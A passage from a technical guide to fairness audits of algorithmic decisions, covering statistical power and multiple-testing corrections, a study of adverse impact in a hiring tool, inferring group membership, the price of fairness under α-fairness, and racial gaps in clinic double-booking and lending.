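| 20% and 25% | About 1,100 |
| 20% and 22.5% | About 4,200 |

With 200 people in each group, a test would detect the difference between 20% and 25% only about 22% of the time. If the comparison group is very large, its rate is known almost exactly, so the smaller group needs only about 550 people instead of 1,100.

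These numbers include only the people used to calculate the rate. A false negative rate, for instance, uses only those who needed help. If a fifth of a group needed help, the auditor needs 2,750 members of the group to find 550 such people. If the group is 2% of the population, that requires 137,500 records. Many local services will never have that many, so they cannot detect a five-point gap for such a group.

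### False alarms when testing many groups

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no gap. If an auditor tests 20 independent groups and none has a real gap, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An auditor who keeps testing groups until one shows a gap will therefore usually find one, even if no gap is real.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each group's p-value must be below 0.0025. (A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the groups did not really differ.) This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, but detecting the difference between 20% and 25% with 80% power then requires about 2,100 people per group instead of 1,100.

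The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups flagged, instead of the chance of having any. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with k × 0.05 divided by the number of tests. The auditor then finds the last p-value that is within its limit, and flags that group and every group before it. Suppose 20 tests produce four p-values below 0.05:

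| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.004 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| 0.006 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| 0.030 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |

The auditor would flag four groups without a correction, three with Benjamini–Hochberg and one with Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg, the less strict correction, suits an audit that decides where to investigate further, because a missed group may go on being harmed, while a false alarm takes up some staff time. Its standard guarantee covers tests that are independent or positively related, and tests on overlapping groups may be neither. Both corrections work only if the auditor counts every test, including those left out of the report.

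### Hiring tools that pass in aggregate

Sometimes the subgroup that matters is defined by both who people are and the decision they faced. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford and Chapman universities, uses records from pymetrics, which screens job applicants for employers. The records cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

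Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as planning and willingness to take risks. For each role, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database by how they play the games. Pymetrics recommends applicants whom the model scores above 0.5, and employers usually reject the rest.

American regulators look for "adverse impact", which means that a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most selected group's and that the difference is statistically significant. The researchers first combined all positions, as the company had done in its own published analysis, and then tested each position separately:

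| Group | Recommended, all positions combined | Ratio to White rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, Benjamini–Hochberg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

Every group passes in the combined figures, but when the 772 positions were tested separately, 82 had an adverse impact on Black applicants after the correction. Because some of those 82 were popular, they received 25.9% of all applications from Black people, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If Black applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of their applications would have led to a recommendation. The equivalent figure for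 Asian applicants is 29,320.

Combining positions by occupation hides most of the problem too. In computing and mathematical jobs, the combined ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the limit, although a sixth of the positions tested had an adverse impact on them. Bommasani and colleagues compare this with a tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, whose combined totals for men and women could still look equal. They note that New York City's official example of how to audit hiring tools appears to merge data from several employers.

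The correction removes 54 of the 136 positions that would otherwise count against Black applicants, and nearly all of those that would count against Hispanic applicants. The researchers use the corrected figures as their main result but say the uncorrected ones may matter just as much for enforcement, since a regulator can choose which employers to investigate.

About 60% of applicants did not state their race. The researchers did not guess it, and they tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated theirs. They expect their count to understate the total harm because it leaves out some applicants and positions. The data also do not show who would have done the job well or whom the employers hired. Adverse impact can justify an investigation but does not prove unlawful discrimination.

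The study also found that some people were rejected for every position they applied to, a disadvantaged group that no demographic category would reveal. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendations, and of those who applied to ten, 4% got none. Both figures are higher than independent decisions would produce. By contrast, in an earlier experiment that sent fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, total rejection was about as common as it would be if decisions were independent. Bommasani and colleagues also had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 of its models. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations, but applicants would need about 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. An auditor can find people who are rejected everywhere only by linking each person's results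 across employers.

### Small groups and non-significant results

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, show how a group's size can determine what an audit reports. Their data are synthetic, so the results are evidence about how audits behave, not about real patients. They simulated 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases, trained models to predict the disease, and looked for gaps in error rates across 15 characteristics. For each characteristic, they also calculated the smallest gap that a test would have an 80% chance of detecting, given how few people in the smallest group had the disease.

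| Characteristic | Largest gap in error rates | People with the disease in the smallest group | Smallest detectable gap | Diseases with a significant gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race | 27 points | 9 | 60 points | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 19 points | 123 | 16 points | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 11 points | 30 | 33 points | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 3 points | 149 | 15 points | 0 of 16 |

The gap by race was larger than the gap by food security but was significant for fewer diseases, because one racial group was so small. Across the 15 characteristics, the correlation between the rankings by gap size and by number of significant results was 0.56. It rose to 0.78 when the researchers divided each gap by the smallest gap detectable for that characteristic. This detectable size is only a rough guide, since it depends on the smallest group alone. For example, the gap by neighbourhood deprivation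 was below its detectable size but was significant for all 16 diseases.

Neither age nor sex had significant results, so an audit that reported only significance would treat them alike. The small gap for sex is at least reassuring, but the test for age could not reliably detect a gap of less than 33 points, so older patients may have been at a serious disadvantage. Roy and colleagues recommend publishing the size of the smallest group and the smallest detectable gap next to every result.

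A confidence interval shows the same thing in a single comparison. Suppose a model misses 25% of the people who need help in one group and 20% in another, with 200 such people in each. The difference is not significant, but the 95% interval runs from 3 points in the first group's favour to 13 points against it. To claim that a group is safe, the auditor should decide beforehand on the largest acceptable gap and check that the whole interval falls within it. Even if both groups have a true miss rate of 20%, showing that they differ by less than 5 points takes about 1,100 people who need help in each, with 80% power and the usual 90% interval for such tests.

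Small groups can also produce large gaps by chance. If 14 groups of 40 people all had a true rate of 20%, the highest and lowest observed rates would differ by about 21 points on average. In the KAISEN data, the largest gap was 70 points, among 14 groups defined by race and insurance combined. The smallest of these groups contained about three people with the disease, and the researchers rightly do not present the gap as a finding.

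One response is to pool small groups, but merging several of them into "other" can hide a badly treated group among well-treated ones. Adding several years of data is safer if the decision rule has not changed. Partial pooling keeps the groups separate and moves each group's rate towards the overall rate:

pooled rate = w × group's rate + (1 − w) × overall rate, where w = n / (n + k)

The constant k is larger when groups generally differ little from each other. Suppose a model misses 8 of 20 people in one group (40%) and 20% of people overall. With k at 60, w is 0.25 and the pooled rate is 25%. Pooled estimates are more accurate on average across many groups, but they hide most of the problem in a small group that really is different. The auditor should therefore publish the unpooled count as well.

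A minimum number of people would be a better rule than a minimum percentage for deciding which small groups to leave out of an audit. Tomar (2025) notes in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* that New York City's rules on hiring tools let auditors exclude categories with less than 2% of the data. Among 200,000 applicants, that could exclude a group of 3,900 people, more than three times as many as are needed to detect a five-point gap.

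### Inferring group membership

When race data are missing, auditors often infer race. A common American method combines surnames with addresses. Suppose census data show that people with a certain surname are equally likely to be Black or White, and that a neighbourhood contains three times as large a share of the country's Black population as of its White population. Someone with that surname in that neighbourhood is then three times as likely to be Black as White, which gives a 75% probability of being Black. The calculation assumes that, within each race, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated.

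Such probabilities can be right on average and still give the wrong gap. Take two areas with 1,000 applicants each. In the first, 80% are Black and the programme selects 36% of all applicants. In the second, 20% are Black and it selects 54%. The auditor can either treat everyone as belonging to their area's majority race or weight each person by the probability of each race. The table compares the resulting estimates with the true gap under two different explanations of the same records:

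| What happens within each area | True gap | Estimate by majority race | Estimate by weighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both races have the same chance | 10.8 points | 18 points | 10.8 points |
| 30% of Black and 60% of White applicants succeed | 30 points | 18 points | 10.8 points |

The records are identical in both rows, so the auditor cannot tell from them which row is true. The weighted estimate is correct only if race makes no difference within an area, which is what an audit for discrimination needs to test. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) found that, in data on American mortgage applications, assigning each person a single race generally overstated the gap, while weighting tended to understate it.

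An auditor can instead report the full range of gaps consistent with the records. In the first area, the programme selected 360 people, and at most 200 of them can be White, so between 160 and 360 are Black. In the second, between 0 and 200 of those selected are Black. Black applicants' overall selection rate is therefore between 16% and 56%, and White applicants' is between 34% and 74%. The true gap could be anything from 58 percentage points against Black applicants to 22 in their favour. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2020) derives the narrowest such ranges for several fairness metrics. The ranges shrink when the proxies predict race more accurately, but adding more records of the same kind does not narrow them. Even a range this wide is useful, because it shows that the organisation needs to ask people their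 race.

### Worst-case methods that need no labels

Some methods work without group data by guarding against high error in any large group. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) examines services that lose the users they serve badly. As those users leave, the service has less data about people like them and serves the remaining ones even worse. The paper's method trains models to reduce the highest average error that any sufficiently large group could have, whoever its members are. In effect, the training concentrates on people with large errors.

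For an audit, the same idea gives an upper limit on the error rate of any group of a given size, without group data. If a model wrongly rejects 100 of 1,000 people, no group of 200 or more can have a wrongful rejection rate above 50%, because there are only 100 wrongful rejections in total. The true rate for any real group is probably much lower. The worst possible group consists of everyone the model got wrong plus some others, and Kearns and colleagues exclude groups defined after the event in this way. Training a model to reduce errors in this worst possible group can also make it concentrate on people whose outcomes are unpredictable or wrongly recorded. Later work, such as Lahoti and colleagues' *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020), therefore considers only groups that can be identified from other recorded characteristics.

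### Legal limits on collecting group data

Organisations sometimes lack group data because the law restricts its collection. European Union data protection law lets organisations process data on ethnic origin, health, religion or sexual orientation only under listed exceptions. Age and sex are not restricted in this way, so a European auditor can usually compare women with men more easily than one ethnic group with another. The AI Act of 2024 added a narrow exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems. It applies only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and the organisation must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

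In the United States, federal rules generally stop lenders from asking applicants about race or sex, although most mortgage lenders have to collect this information. Restrictions like these protect people from misuse of their data but make discrimination harder to prove. Where the law allows, an organisation can ask people to volunteer the information and have a separate body store it, so that the staff who make decisions never see it.

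New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish audits by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, along with the number of people whose category is unknown. That number matters because people who decline to answer may fare differently from those who answer.

### How often a fairness gain hides an intersectional loss

Tomar tested how missing group data affect the choice between methods for making a model fairer. Using US census data to predict four outcomes, including income and employment, Tomar compared ordinary training with four fairness methods. The comparison was repeated with five random seeds (the numbers that start a computer's random choices) and 28 ways of dividing the data. Tomar then hid some or all of the race and sex labels from the fairness methods but kept the full labels for measuring the results.

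Tomar counted every case in which a fairness method narrowed the gap between racial groups or between sexes by at least one percentage point. In 69.9% of these 31,154 cases, either the corresponding gap between combinations of race and sex grew by at least one point, or accuracy in the worst-served combination fell by at least half a point.

Much of this apparent harm to intersectional groups from fairness methods also happens by chance. Tomar compared pairs of ordinary models, trained with complete labels and no fairness method, that differed only in their random seed. When one model in a pair happened to have a smaller gap by race or sex, it was worse for intersectional groups 55.0% of the time. The seed also determined which records were sampled, so this figure reflects rerunning the whole audit, not just variation in training. The rate is less surprising given how small the groups were.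 The median group had 161 people, and at that size an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 3 points, six times the half-point drop that counted as a loss.

Nearly all of the excess came from one method, which sets a different threshold for each group to equalise error rates:

| Cases counted | Share with an intersectional loss |
| --- | --- |
| All fairness methods | 69.9% |
| Separate thresholds only | 94.2% |
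| All methods except separate thresholds | 46.9% |
| Separate thresholds, accuracy within one point of ordinary training | 61.7% |
| Chance comparison | 55.0% |

Separate thresholds reduced accuracy by 13.3 points both for the whole population and for the worst-served combination, so the method mostly levelled down. Only 1.7% of its improvements kept accuracy within one point of ordinary training. Among those, the 95% interval for the share with a loss is 53.5% to 70.1%, which includes the share expected by chance.

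Hiding labels mattered less than expected. It changed which method the audit recommended in 37.3% of comparisons, while rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different seed changed the recommendation in 53.8%. This does not show that an institution can manage without group data, because Tomar always had the full labels when measuring harm, and an auditor cannot calculate the intersectional losses without them. Tomar advises rerunning the audit with other seeds and publishing how often the result changes, which takes little extra work for an auditor who has the labels.

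## Changing the objective or adding constraints to protect the worst-off

When an audit finds that a recommendation would hurt the worst-off, the organisation has to repair the model, either by adding a constraint, which rules out some plans, or by changing the objective, which changes how plans rank. Both repairs worsen the result on the original objective, and both can fail to help the people they are meant to protect.

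### Constraints on the clinic plan

A floor is a minimum level of service for a group. With a floor of 20 remote days, the optimiser returns to today's plan, and the average falls from 10.1 units to 9.4. The health service gives up 700 of a possible 10,100 units, and this 6.9% loss is called the price of fairness. Each of the ten extra remote days reduces the total by 70 units, which is the shadow price of the legal minimum.

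Other constraints lead to different plans:

| Constraint | Condition | Remote days | Units per town resident | Units per remote resident | Price of fairness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal minimum only | r ≥ 10 | 10 | 11 | 2 | 0% |
| Remote days per head at least equal to town's | r/100 ≥ t/900 | 12 | 10.8 | 2.4 | 1.4% |
| Floor at today's benefit | 0.2r ≥ 4 | 20 | 10 | 4 | 6.9% |
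| Limit on the gap | 0.1t − 0.2r ≤ 3 | 30 | 9 | 6 | 13.9% |
| Equal benefit | 0.1t = 0.2r | 40 | 8 | 8 | 20.8% |

Only today's plan satisfies a rule that nobody in either place may lose, because giving town residents 10 units and remote residents 4 already takes all 120 days. The rule therefore protects the existing division of services, however unfair that is. A floor can be impossible to meet. Giving everyone 9 units would take 90 town days and 45 remote days, 15 more than the budget allows, so the solver would return no plan.

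The price of fairness depends on what counts as the best attainable total. The figures above treat the legal minimum as fixed. If the law did not require any remote days, the best total would be 10,800 units, and the price of fairness for 20 remote days would be 13%. The calculation also gives every unit equal weight, whoever receives it, which may be the fault that the constraint is meant to correct. Today's plan scores higher than the recommendation on Atkinson's measure with an inequality aversion of 1.4, so the floor causes no loss by that measure.

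In the clinic example every protected day costs the same, but usually the cost rises as protection increases. In the court-ride simulation by Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, Black residents live farther from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. The table shows how many extra people in each group would get to court under the best plan for each division of the rides:

| Rides offered to Black residents | Black residents | White residents | Total | White appearances lost per Black appearance gained since the row above |
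| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 220 | 510 | 730 | |
| 50% | 355 | 355 | 710 | 1.1 |
| 70% | 430 | 190 | 620 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 470 | 50 | 520 | 3.5 |

An equal split causes little overall loss, but at 70% the loss reaches 15%. An organisation can run its optimiser at several levels of protection to see where the loss starts to climb before choosing one.

### Objectives that count the worst-off more

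Instead of setting a floor, the health service could multiply each unit of remote benefit by a weight, w, and maximise 90t + 20wr, but this works badly. With w at 4.4, a remote day counts as 88, less than the 90 for a town day, so the optimiser still leaves the remote area at the legal minimum. With w at 4.6, a remote day counts as 92, so the optimiser sends all 120 days to the remote area and none to town. No fixed weight makes a plan between these extremes the single best one, because the weight stays the same however much the remote residents already have.

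The remedy is a weight that falls as people's benefit rises. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, analyse a family of objectives with this property, known as α-fairness. If n people have utilities u₁ to uₙ, the planner maximises:

Σ uⱼ^(1−α) / (1 − α), or Σ log uⱼ when α = 1

The parameter α represents inequality aversion and is equivalent to ε in Atkinson's measure. The objective is the plain sum at α = 0 and approaches maximin as α tends to infinity. Engineers call the solution at α = 1 proportional fairness.

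For the clinics, we can find the best plan by asking what one more day adds in each place. A town day gives each of 900 people another 0.1 units, and each unit counts (0.1t)^(−α), so the day adds 90 × (0.1t)^(−α). A remote day adds 20 × (0.2r)^(−α). If one of these were larger, moving a day there would raise the score, so at the best plan they are equal. Rearranging gives:

r/t = ½ × (2/9)^(1/α)

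This formula and t + r = 120 determine the plan unless α is below about 0.88. In that case, the formula gives fewer than 10 remote days, so the legal minimum of 10 applies.

| α | Remote days | Units per town resident | Units per remote resident | Price of fairness | Shortfall from the best possible minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 11 | 2 | 0% | 75% |
| 1 | 12 | 10.8 | 2.4 | 1.4% | 70% |
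| 2 | 22.9 | 9.7 | 4.6 | 8.9% | 43% |
| 5 | 32.4 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 15.5% | 19% |
| Maximin limit | 40 | 8 | 8 | 20.8% | 0% |

The last column shows what Bertsimas and colleagues call the price of efficiency, the counterpart to the price of fairness. It measures how far the worst-off person's utility falls below the highest minimum that any plan could achieve. Readers tend to notice whichever loss a report includes, so an auditor should include both.

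These results treat every resident as a separate party. If the planner instead treats each place as one party, using its residents' average benefit, α = 1 gives each place 60 days. Remote residents then get 12 units and town residents 6, so the town is worse off. α is still 1, but each remote resident now counts nine times as much as a town resident. An auditor therefore needs to know both the value of α and what the formula counts as a party.

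One defence of α = 1 does not require comparing one person's welfare with another's. In *Harm Ratio*, Ebadian, Freeman and Shah propose a test of whether one group is doing badly because the planner is serving another. A group has a complaint if taking resources from the other group could multiply every member's utility by more than the ratio of the two groups' combined size to its own. For the remote residents, that ratio is 1,000/100, or 10. If they got every clinic day, each would get 24 units, which is 12 times what the recommendation gives them, so they have a complaint. Under equal days per head, 24 units would be exactly 10 times what they get, so they would have no complaint.

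Ebadian and colleagues prove that the α = 1 plan, which has the highest product of utilities, passes this test if the set of possible outcomes meets two mild mathematical conditions. Today's plan also passes, so the test does not settle the choice between 12 remote days and 20. It detects a group that the planner has neglected, but it does not give priority to people who have little.

### How high the price can go

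Bertsimas and colleagues also prove a limit on the price of fairness that holds for any problem meeting three conditions. The set of possible outcomes must be closed and bounded, any mixture of two possible outcomes must itself be possible, and every party must have the same maximum achievable utility, meaning the most it could get if the planner served it alone. For n parties:

price of fairness ≤ 1 − min [(x^(1+1/α) + n − x) / (x^(1+1/α) + (n − x)x)]

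The minimum is over all x between 1 and n. At α = 1 the limit simplifies to 1 − (2√n − 1)/n, and for maximin it is 1 − 4n/(n + 1)².

| Parties | α = 1 | α = 2 | Maximin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8.6% | 9.7% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 46.8% | 56.3% | 66.9% |
| 100 | 81.0% | 90.0% | 96.1% |

The limits are high because losses that large do occur in some problems, as one of the paper's examples shows. Suppose a network has five links. Five users need one link each, and five others need all five links at once. The largest total comes from giving each short-distance user a whole link, which adds up to 5. Under maximin, the six users on each link share it equally, so all ten users get one-sixth and the total is about 1.67. The total falls by 67% because each unit given to a long-distance user takes one unit from each of the five short-distance users.

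*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) improves these results. For two parties with equal maxima, it lowers the limit at α = 1 from 8.6% to 6.7%. It also covers parties with unequal maxima, which are common when the planner measures utility in natural units such as years of life. The price of fairness can then be highest when one party could gain a great deal and all the others very little.

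In an audit, the limits are most useful for identifying problems that need a closer look, which are those with many parties, some of whom need far more resources to serve than others. They are a poor guide to the price of fairness in any particular plan. Even if the clinic's 1,000 residents all had the same maximum, the limit at α = 1 would be about 94%, while the actual price is 1.4%. An organisation that rejects a fairness requirement as too expensive should have run its own optimiser with the requirement included.

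### The patients who wait in double-booked slots

Appointment scheduling is a well-documented case where changing the objective worked better than changing the predictions. *Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2021) studied a large American specialty clinic whose Black patients missed more appointments than its other patients. About 60% of the clinic's patients were White and 30% Black (Healthcare Brew, *Black patients wait longer to see their doc*, 2023), and the data covered about 40,000 appointments (Jercich, *Study*, Healthcare IT News).

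Clinics often book two patients into one slot in case one doesn't turn up. Newer systems use machine learning to predict each patient's chance of attending, then choose the schedule that minimises a weighted sum of patients' waiting time, doctors' idle time and doctors' overtime. This schedule puts the patients least likely to attend in the double-booked slots or just after them. When both patients in a slot turn up, one has to wait. If their decisions are independent, this happens 36% of the time when each has a 60% chance of attending, and 81% of the time when each has a 90% chance.

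*Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the result with five patients and four half-hour slots. Two Black patients share a slot and a third has the next one. If both of the first two attend, one waits half an hour and the third is delayed too. Of the two non-Black patients, one never waits, and the other waits only if all three Black patients attend. This gap can arise even when the predictions are accurate and the scheduler doesn't use race, because missed appointments are more common among people who lack transport, child care or time off work, and in the United States those people are more often Black.

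With the usual objective, Black patients at the clinic waited about 30% longer than other patients. Samorani and colleagues compared several remedies, and Shanklin and colleagues report the results:

| Scheduling method | Extra waiting time for Black patients | Loss of schedule quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual predictions and objective | About 30% | None |
| Same predicted attendance for everyone | 0% | 14% |
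| Predictions without socio-economic data | 10% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the racial group expected to wait longest | Not statistically significant | 1% |

Removing data such as postcode and employment made the predictions worse but left a third of the gap, because a patient's record of missed appointments also correlates with race. The race-aware objective kept the accurate predictions and changed how the scheduler used them. It made the schedules only slightly worse overall, probably because many schedules are nearly as good as the best one. For example, if two patients each have a 60% chance of attending, replacing one with a patient who has a 65% chance raises the probability that both attend only from 36% to 39%.

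A scheduler could satisfy a rule that waits must be equal by making patients in the shorter-waiting groups wait longer. That would not improve the race-aware score, because only the longest-waiting group's time counts. Even so, a smaller percentage gap does not show which groups gained. In INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), Harris calls the result "a rare win-win-win situation". To check that, an auditor would need each group's average wait in minutes, before and after the change.

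The comparison also depends on judging every method by the racial gap. Minimising the wait of the individuals expected to wait longest protects the worst-off patients of any race, and a clinic concerned about them might accept the 8% racial gap under this method. The race-aware method protects a group's average wait. It could close the gap by giving better slots to Black patients who usually attend, while those without a car or child care still face long waits.

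### Whether a scheduler may use race

Shanklin and colleagues wrote in 2022 that American law regulated the explicit use of race in housing, lending and hiring but not in healthcare. They thought federal guidelines against using racial data in critical tasks, such as diagnosis, were less likely to rule out its use in booking appointments. Samorani told Healthcare Brew in March 2023 that healthcare was "quite unregulated" in this respect.

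A clinic that uses race to assign appointments takes a legal risk. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, which most American clinics do. In June 2023 the Supreme Court held that Harvard's race-conscious admissions violated that law. A court might view a scheduler that evens out waiting times more favourably than a university that rations places, but a clinic could not count on it. Using race to measure the gap in waiting times is easier to defend than using it to assign appointments.

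A clinic can also reserve some desirable slots for the patients most likely to miss their appointments. Shanklin and colleagues suggest reserving at least 20% of these slots for the third of patients at highest risk, which should help Black patients without using their race. They give no results for this rule, so a clinic would have to test it. The same method can address differences by sex or income. In an interview for Virginia Commonwealth University's *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Harris says clinics should check for these differences too, and warns that some patients may question the need for change or take offence that the bias occurred.

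New schedulers do not necessarily protect the worst-off patients. *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Amalina and An, 2026) describes a system that decides whether to book a patient alone, double-book them or reject the request. Its three objectives are to use slots effectively, avoid two patients attending at once, and keep expected attendance close to one patient per slot. The model leaves out waiting times, and none of its objectives depends on which patients share slots. An auditor would have to add waiting times and account for who shares slots before the optimiser's trade-offs could show any harm to one group.

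### Equality that helps nobody

Equalising benefit between the two clinic areas gives up 20.8% of the total benefit but doubles what remote residents get today. This is possible only because the service can send more clinics to the remote area. If only one vehicle can manage the remote road, and it is available for 20 days, remote residents can get at most 4 units each. To equalise benefit, the optimiser then has to cut the town to 4 units each as well, so it schedules 40 town days and 20 remote days and leaves 60 days unused. Town residents lose 6 units each compared with today, and remote residents gain nothing.

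This is levelling down. An auditor can recognise it from the unused days and from the budget's shadow price, which is zero because an extra day would add nothing. A more general check is to look for another feasible plan that makes someone better off and nobody worse off, as today's plan does here. If the service instead maximised the remote residents' level first and the total second, it would get 20 remote days and 100 town days with the same vehicle.

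Tightening a fairness constraint can leave both groups worse off. In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen show this for a classifier that must keep the difference between two groups' results within a set tolerance. Lowering the tolerance moves the classifier's boundary, which can change who is accepted and who is rejected. An organisation that always picks the classifier with the smaller gap will therefore sometimes pick one that is worse for both groups. Hu and Chen also give a method for tracing each group's welfare as the tolerance changes, which shows where tightening stops helping.

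Less extreme cases are common. In Tomar's census experiments, setting separate thresholds for each group mostly levelled down. An organisation may still want a constraint for its own sake. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues point out that someone can believe judging people by their race is wrong whatever the consequences, or can value a constraint only because it usually leads to better results. The second view gives no reason to keep a constraint that makes disadvantaged people worse off. Someone who keeps it on principle should still tell those people how much worse off it makes them.

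### Help that becomes a burden

A constraint can also do harm by extending an offer to people who will be worse off for accepting it. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (the lending study that defines active and relative harm) models this for credit. A borrower who repays gets a higher credit score, and one who defaults gets a lower score. A fairness rule that raises a group's approval rate can therefore lower its average score later.

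Suppose repayment adds 75 points and default removes 150. A loan then raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan will lend only to people whose chance is above 80%. In a disadvantaged group of 100 people, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 70% chance and 50 have a 40% chance:

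| Approval rate | Who gets loans | Average change in score across the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | Those at 90% | +10.5 |
| 50% | Also those at 70% | +12.75 |
| 80% | Also 30 of those at 40% | −5.25 |

Demographic parity helps the disadvantaged group when the better-off group's approval rate is 50%. When that rate is 80%, demographic parity leaves the disadvantaged group worse off than if nobody had received a loan. This active harm starts at an approval rate of about 71%. Relative harm, which means the disadvantaged group would do better under the bank's own rule, starts at about 54%.

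The study shows that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise a group's scores, leave them unchanged or lower them, depending on how the scores are distributed. The bank's own rule never causes active harm if, as here, a default hurts the bank relatively more than the borrower. The model covers one round of lending and treats the credit score as the outcome that matters, so it leaves out what the borrower did with the money.

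This result is relevant to Shanklin and colleagues' proposal that a bank could reserve some approvals for the third of applicants most likely to default, instead of using a racial quota. A similar quota for appointments gives high-risk patients better slots, but a loan quota could leave high-risk applicants with debts they cannot repay. The auditor should therefore estimate how selection would affect the people a constraint would add, who are often people the institution has rarely selected before. A grant, a smaller loan or better terms might help these loan applicants where an ordinary loan would not.

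### A protected group and its poorest members

An optimiser meets a constraint using as few resources as it can. Suppose 60 of the 100 remote residents live in a village and 40 live on scattered farms. A day in the village yields 24 units and a day among the farms yields 16. Today the clinic spends 10 days in each, so everyone gets 4 units. The new plan must keep the remote average at 4 units. The optimiser does this with 16.7 days in the village and none among the farms, and sends the days it saves to town. The plan complies because the remote average is still 4 units, but villagers get 6.7 units each and farm residents get none.

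Quotas have the same weakness. If a programme must give a third of its places to a disadvantaged group and otherwise selects people by expected gain, it will fill the quota with the members expected to gain the most. In the Kenyan cash-transfer experiment, people who gained more tended to be less poor, so a quota could go to the better-off members of the group.

A separate floor for the farms would solve the problem in this example, but nobody can write a floor for every possible subgroup. The service could instead set a floor on the average level of the worst-off tenth or quarter of residents, whoever they turn out to be. That requires estimating each person's level, and how well the constraint works depends on the accuracy of those estimates. If the model underestimates how far farm residents are from the village clinic, it will count benefits that they never receive.

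### Choosing between a floor, a weight and a parity rule

A floor is the best choice when people should not fall below a certain level, such as enough visits to manage a chronic illness or the service they already depend on. It protects a small group no matter how many people would gain from breaking it, which no finite α can guarantee. But a floor does not make the optimiser give the group anything more. A floor set at today's level will keep the remote residents at 4 units even if the budget doubles, because the total still grows fastest when the extra budget goes to town.

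A declining weight, as in α-fairness, suits an organisation that wants the worst-off to share in improvements but will accept small losses to them in exchange for large gains elsewhere. With an α of 2, doubling the budget doubles both the remote and the town days. The organisation has to justify its value of α and measure benefit in units that mean the same for everyone. It can infer the value from the weights implied by its past decisions, or show people the plans in the α table and ask which they prefer, which will produce more useful answers than asking for a number.

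Parity is harder to justify as a general rule, because it concerns only the gap between groups. It suits cases where everyone has an equal claim to the same thing and one person can have more without another having less, such as accurate translation of a benefits form. Waiting times for similar appointments nearly fit, although even there it was better to minimise the longest-waiting group's time than to require equal waits. An organisation that adopts parity should apply it to the benefit each group receives instead of selection rates, allow a tolerance, and forbid any plan that closes the gap by making one group worse off without making the other better off.

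These designs can be combined. The health service could require at least 4 units for remote residents and use α = 2 above that level. The floor would currently make no difference, because α = 2 already gives them 4.6 units, but it would take effect if conditions changed and α = 2 alone gave them less than 4.

### Testing the revised recommendation

Repairing a model produces a new recommendation that can fail in new ways, so the auditor should repeat the whole comparison with the baseline, for the same people and subgroups as before. Confirming that the constraint holds is not enough, because the optimiser guarantees this only for its own predictions. Osei found with census incomes that a constraint that holds exactly for predictions can leave much of the gap in real outcomes.

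The auditor should also change the inputs and rerun each design. Suppose the bridge closes and a remote day yields 15 units instead of 20:

| Design | Remote days before | Remote days after | Units per remote resident before | Units per remote resident after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Floor of 20 days | 20 | 20 | 4 | 3 |
| Floor of 4 units | 20 | 26.7 | 4 | 4 |
| Fixed weight of 4.6 | 120 | 10 | 24 | 1.5 |
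| α = 1 | 12 | 12 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| α = 2 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Maximin | 40 | 48 | 8 | 7.2 |

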